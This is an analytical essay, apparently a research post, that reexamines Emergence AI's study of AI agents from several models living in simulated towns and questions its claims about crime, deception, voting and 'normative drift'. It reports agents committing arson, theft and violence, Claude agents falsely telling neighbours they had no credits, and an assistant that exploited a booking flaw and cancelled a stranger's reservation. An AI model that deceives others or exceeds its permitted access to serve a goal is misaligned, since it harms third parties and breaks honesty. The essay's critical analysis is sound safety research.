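The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three. The instructions about violence were also ambiguous. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, but it also described physical violence as criminal.

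Each agent had a role with its own aim. The conflict mediator's instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", while the community anchor's were to preserve the town's history and build its traditions. Every town had the same ten roles. Agents therefore had different aims even in the single-model towns, and the mixed town added differences between models.

### Five outcomes

The survival figures below come from Akkil and colleagues. The crime counts come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's own summary of the study, and the voting figures come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*.

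| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Proposals | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 10 | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | No votes cast |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 37% |

The last column is almost certainly the share of votes cast against proposals, which is how Akkil and colleagues define their measure. Gizmodo treats it as the share of proposals that failed, which would mean the mixed town rejected 37% of its 59 proposals. On that reading, the Claude town passed 98% of its 58 proposals, or 57. Each needed at least six votes to pass, so the town would have cast at least 342 votes in favour, but it cast only 332 votes in total. The share of proposals that failed in the mixed town could therefore be well above or below 37%.

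The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week. In the Grok town, one agent punched another within hours of the start and the victim hit back. Threats and theft followed in the next 90 minutes, and the whole population died in about four days. Every Gemini agent survived, but crimes were still rising when the run ended. The ranking of the five towns depends on the measure, since the GPT-5-mini town would come second on crime alone and the Gemini town would tie for first on survival alone. The two towns whose agents all died are also stable, but only because no agents are left to act.

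The Claude town did best on both measures, and its agents added 32 articles to their constitution. But it also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told a neighbour that it had no credits and would shut down without help, when the town's ledger showed that the agent had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues consider 98% support for proposals too high, since it suggests that agents approved them without much scrutiny.

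### What the parts would predict

In the mixed town, three agents ran on Gemini, three on Grok, two on Claude and two on GPT-5-mini. In the single-model towns, all the Gemini and Claude agents survived and all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents died. The same outcomes would have left five survivors in the mixed town, but only three agents survived, so at least two Gemini or Claude agents must have died there.

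The same method predicts about 260 crimes in the mixed town, based on 68.3 crimes per agent in the Gemini town and 18.3 in the Grok town. The mixed town had three agents of each model, and its other four agents would add less than one crime in total. Emergence AI counted 352 crimes, about a third more than predicted.

The mixed town did worse on survival and, by Emergence AI's count, on crime than its models' separate results would predict. The company suggests that the mixture may have partly restrained escalation, because the town's results fell between the extremes. However, a mixture's results would fall there even if its members had no effect on one another.

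The result on crime is shaky, however. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown of the mixed town's crimes by agent adds up to 237, which is 9% below the prediction instead of a third above it. An automatic classifier flagged 600 actions, but that figure includes lies, failed attempts and diary entries that only mention a crime. The paper also lists 28 arsons by one agent, Flora, in the breakdown but 56 in its account of the run. Until someone reconciles these counts, we can't tell whether mixing the models raised or lowered crime.

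Lifespans also complicate the prediction. A Grok agent in the Grok town had only about four days to commit crimes, so one that lived longer in the mixed town could commit more in total even if it committed fewer per day.

### Why the mixed town calmed down

In the mixed town, unlike the others, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A less encouraging explanation is that most of them had died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown. Other residents proposed deleting Mira, and Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote in favour. Losing such an agent would reduce crime even if the others behaved as before.

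The deaths also changed how the town could govern itself. Changing the rules takes 70% of the vote. If only living agents count and three are left, two of them make up only 67%, so each survivor becomes a veto player who can block any change, even if no one has become more stubborn.

The agents passed a proposal to create a new resident, an agent called Lux, and the survivors spent days preparing a welcome for it. With a fourth agent, three votes would have been enough to pass a law, so no single agent could have blocked one. The system recorded the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared.

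### Agents behaved differently in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compared the share of agents' actions that broke the rules in each setting. This keeps unequal lifespans from distorting the comparison.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

In what has been called "normative drift", an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. On this account, the mixed town made the Grok agents much more peaceful and the Claude agents slightly less peaceful.

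The change in the Claude agents amounts to three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

Emergence AI presents this as evidence that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade may have been disposed to retaliate after serious harm all along. Nobody set fire to its home in the Claude town, so the disposition would not have shown there. Developers who accept Emergence AI's explanation would try to protect agents from bad influences. If the disposition was already present, they could instead find it before deployment by testing how a single agent responds when another one destroys its property.

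There is also too little data to conclude much about Kade alone. In the Claude town, the same character took 1,826 actions without an offence. Even if its true offence rate were the same in both towns, it would have about a one in four chance of going that long without one. But the other nine Claude agents also committed no offences, which makes a real difference more likely.

The drop among the Grok agents is much larger, from 4.6% to 0.4%. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to a law-abiding majority restraining them, although elsewhere they describe the mixed town's majority as high-violation. Their breakdown supports the first description, since eight of the ten agents committed only 21 crimes between them.

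Even so, influence isn't the only possible cause. Violence in the Grok town spread through retaliation, and a Grok agent with only two others of its kind around may have had fewer attacks to retaliate against. The roles also differed. Grok ran the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist in the mixed town, but in its own town it also ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were both involved in the fights on the first evening. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would help separate the effect of the other agents from the effect of roles, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

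Agents with the same model and setting can behave very differently, whether because of their roles or by chance. Of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town, one broke the rules in 7.8% of its actions, another in 3.1%, and the third, the conflict mediator, in 0.6%.

The deception counts are weak evidence that Claude agents lied less in the mixed town than in the Claude town. None of the mixed town's 12 confirmed lies came from Claude agents, and ten came from Gemini agents. But the Claude town's count is inflated because a message to five neighbours counts as five lies. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all the deception flagged there came from about six episodes. At that rate, the mixed town's two Claude agents would have produced about one episode, so it is unremarkable that they produced none.

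### Skill, roles and a single run

The models differ in skill as well as in whatever values they have. The GPT-5-mini agents may have died because they planned badly, not because they cared little about survival. If so, adding them to a town increases its variation in competence, and a later collapse would be weak evidence about the effects of value diversity.

Akkil and colleagues ran each kind of town several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each, so we don't know how much the number of survivors varies from run to run. If the mixed town sometimes ends with five survivors and sometimes with one, the gap between the three reported and the five predicted could be due to chance.

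They also tried only one of the 25,200 ways to assign this mix of models to the ten roles. Flora's role was to control the flow of resources and, if useful, to "destabilize rivals". A Claude agent in that role might have behaved less aggressively, or the role might have made any model aggressive. An experiment on value diversity would be easier to interpret if all ten agents ran on one model, had the same role, and differed only in their concern for one another, with the average level held fixed.

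The researchers used cheaper versions of the models because a run of this length is expensive. More capable models might keep more agents alive, or use opportunities for crime more effectively.

The study also comes from a company with an interest in its conclusions. Emergence AI builds autonomous agents for businesses, according to Verdict. It argues that training alone can't keep agents within bounds and that they need "formally verified safety architectures", which restrict what an agent can do. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such a product. That doesn't make the data wrong, and Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and logs, so others can check the crime counts. But the study doesn't test the product, because no town ran both with and without it.

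### Similar aims on a shared service

Deployed agents already compete for shared resources. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant exploited a security flaw to reserve places for him months further ahead than the gym allowed. When he then wanted a better position on a waiting list, the assistant found that any user could cancel another's reservation and removed a stranger from the list.

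The assistant did what its user wanted, at someone else's expense. If the stranger had had the same kind of assistant, it could have removed the first user in return, and the list would have kept changing for as long as both assistants kept trying. The two assistants would have had the same kind of values, since each would have been serving its own user. A simple check that stops users from cancelling one another's bookings would end the contest without changing either assistant's values.

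Crawlers, which are programs that gather text, have done wider damage. Willis and colleagues note that crawlers have knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. A crawler is a much simpler agent than an assistant, but the server it uses is a common-pool resource, like a fishery.

Suppose a site can send 100 pages a second, and ten crawlers each request 15. The site can serve any six of them, but all ten together request 150 pages a second, and the site fails for everybody, including the people who keep their code there. If a developer withdraws one crawler, the other nine still request 135, so the site stays down and that developer gets no text from it. This can happen even when none of the crawlers is hostile and all of them have much the same goal.

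The case shows that agents with similar aims can ruin a shared resource, but not that more varied aims would have saved it. The server's load depends on the total number of requests, so five crawlers that request 5 pages a second and five that request 25 would overload it just as badly. Variety alone doesn't change that total, much as it didn't change the total catch of two boats that both kept fishing. A limit of 10 pages a second for each crawler would keep the site running if the site can identify which crawler sent each request.

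A website regains its capacity as soon as the requests stop, unlike a fishery, where the fish have to breed. Lasting damage is more likely to come from how people respond, for example if a volunteer who pays for a small server decides it is no longer worth the trouble.

Agents from the same developer can still coordinate harmfully. In July 2026, hundreds of one developer's agents joined in an unauthorised attack.

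### Observation without a comparison group

Cases like these come to light because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents with similar aims leave a resource such as a website intact. They also don't show how agents with different aims would have treated the same site, because nobody ran that comparison.

On Moltbook, a social network where AI agents with many different owners talk to one another in public, the number of owners is a poor measure of how much the agents' values differ. Different owners may use the same model and give it similar instructions. This weakens the case for Moltbook as a better place to study value diversity.

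If posts on such a network become more alike over a month, the agents may have influenced one another, as in Xu and colleagues' study, where groups lost diversity after seeing one another's answers. Or a developer may have updated a model that many of the agents run on. The posts may also have become more alike only because some agents joined or left. For example, consider 20 agents whose concern for others is scored from 0 to 10, with ten at 2 and ten at 8. If eight of the agents at 2 stop posting, the average gap between two members falls from 3.2 to 1.8, although no agent's score has changed.

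Following the same agents over time would rule out that last explanation, but not the others. All the agents may have responded to the same news event. Or their owners may have rewritten the agents' instructions after reading what other agents posted, in which case the network changed the agents' values indirectly, through people.

Norms are just as hard to trace. If agents regularly warn one another against sharing passwords, the community may have developed a rule, or the models may have learned it in training. Comparing newcomers with established members would help to distinguish these explanations, because an agent that gives the warning before reading any other posts can't have learned it from the community.

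The same caution applies if a community breaks down. Its members may have wanted incompatible things, but owners may also have lost interest and switched their agents off, or the site may have become slow. A researcher who saw only that a varied community had collapsed couldn't tell which of these was the cause. Comparing it with a less varied community that survived wouldn't help much, because the two would probably also differ in size, age, subject and models.

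A site's operator could make a proper comparison by assigning new agents to forums at random. One set of forums could receive agents with middling concern for others, and another equal numbers of very selfish and very caring agents, so that both sets had the same average. The operator would have to measure that concern from the agents' behavior, since their owners' instructions may not have worked. If the second set then broke down more often under the same rules and traffic, the spread of values would be a likely cause.
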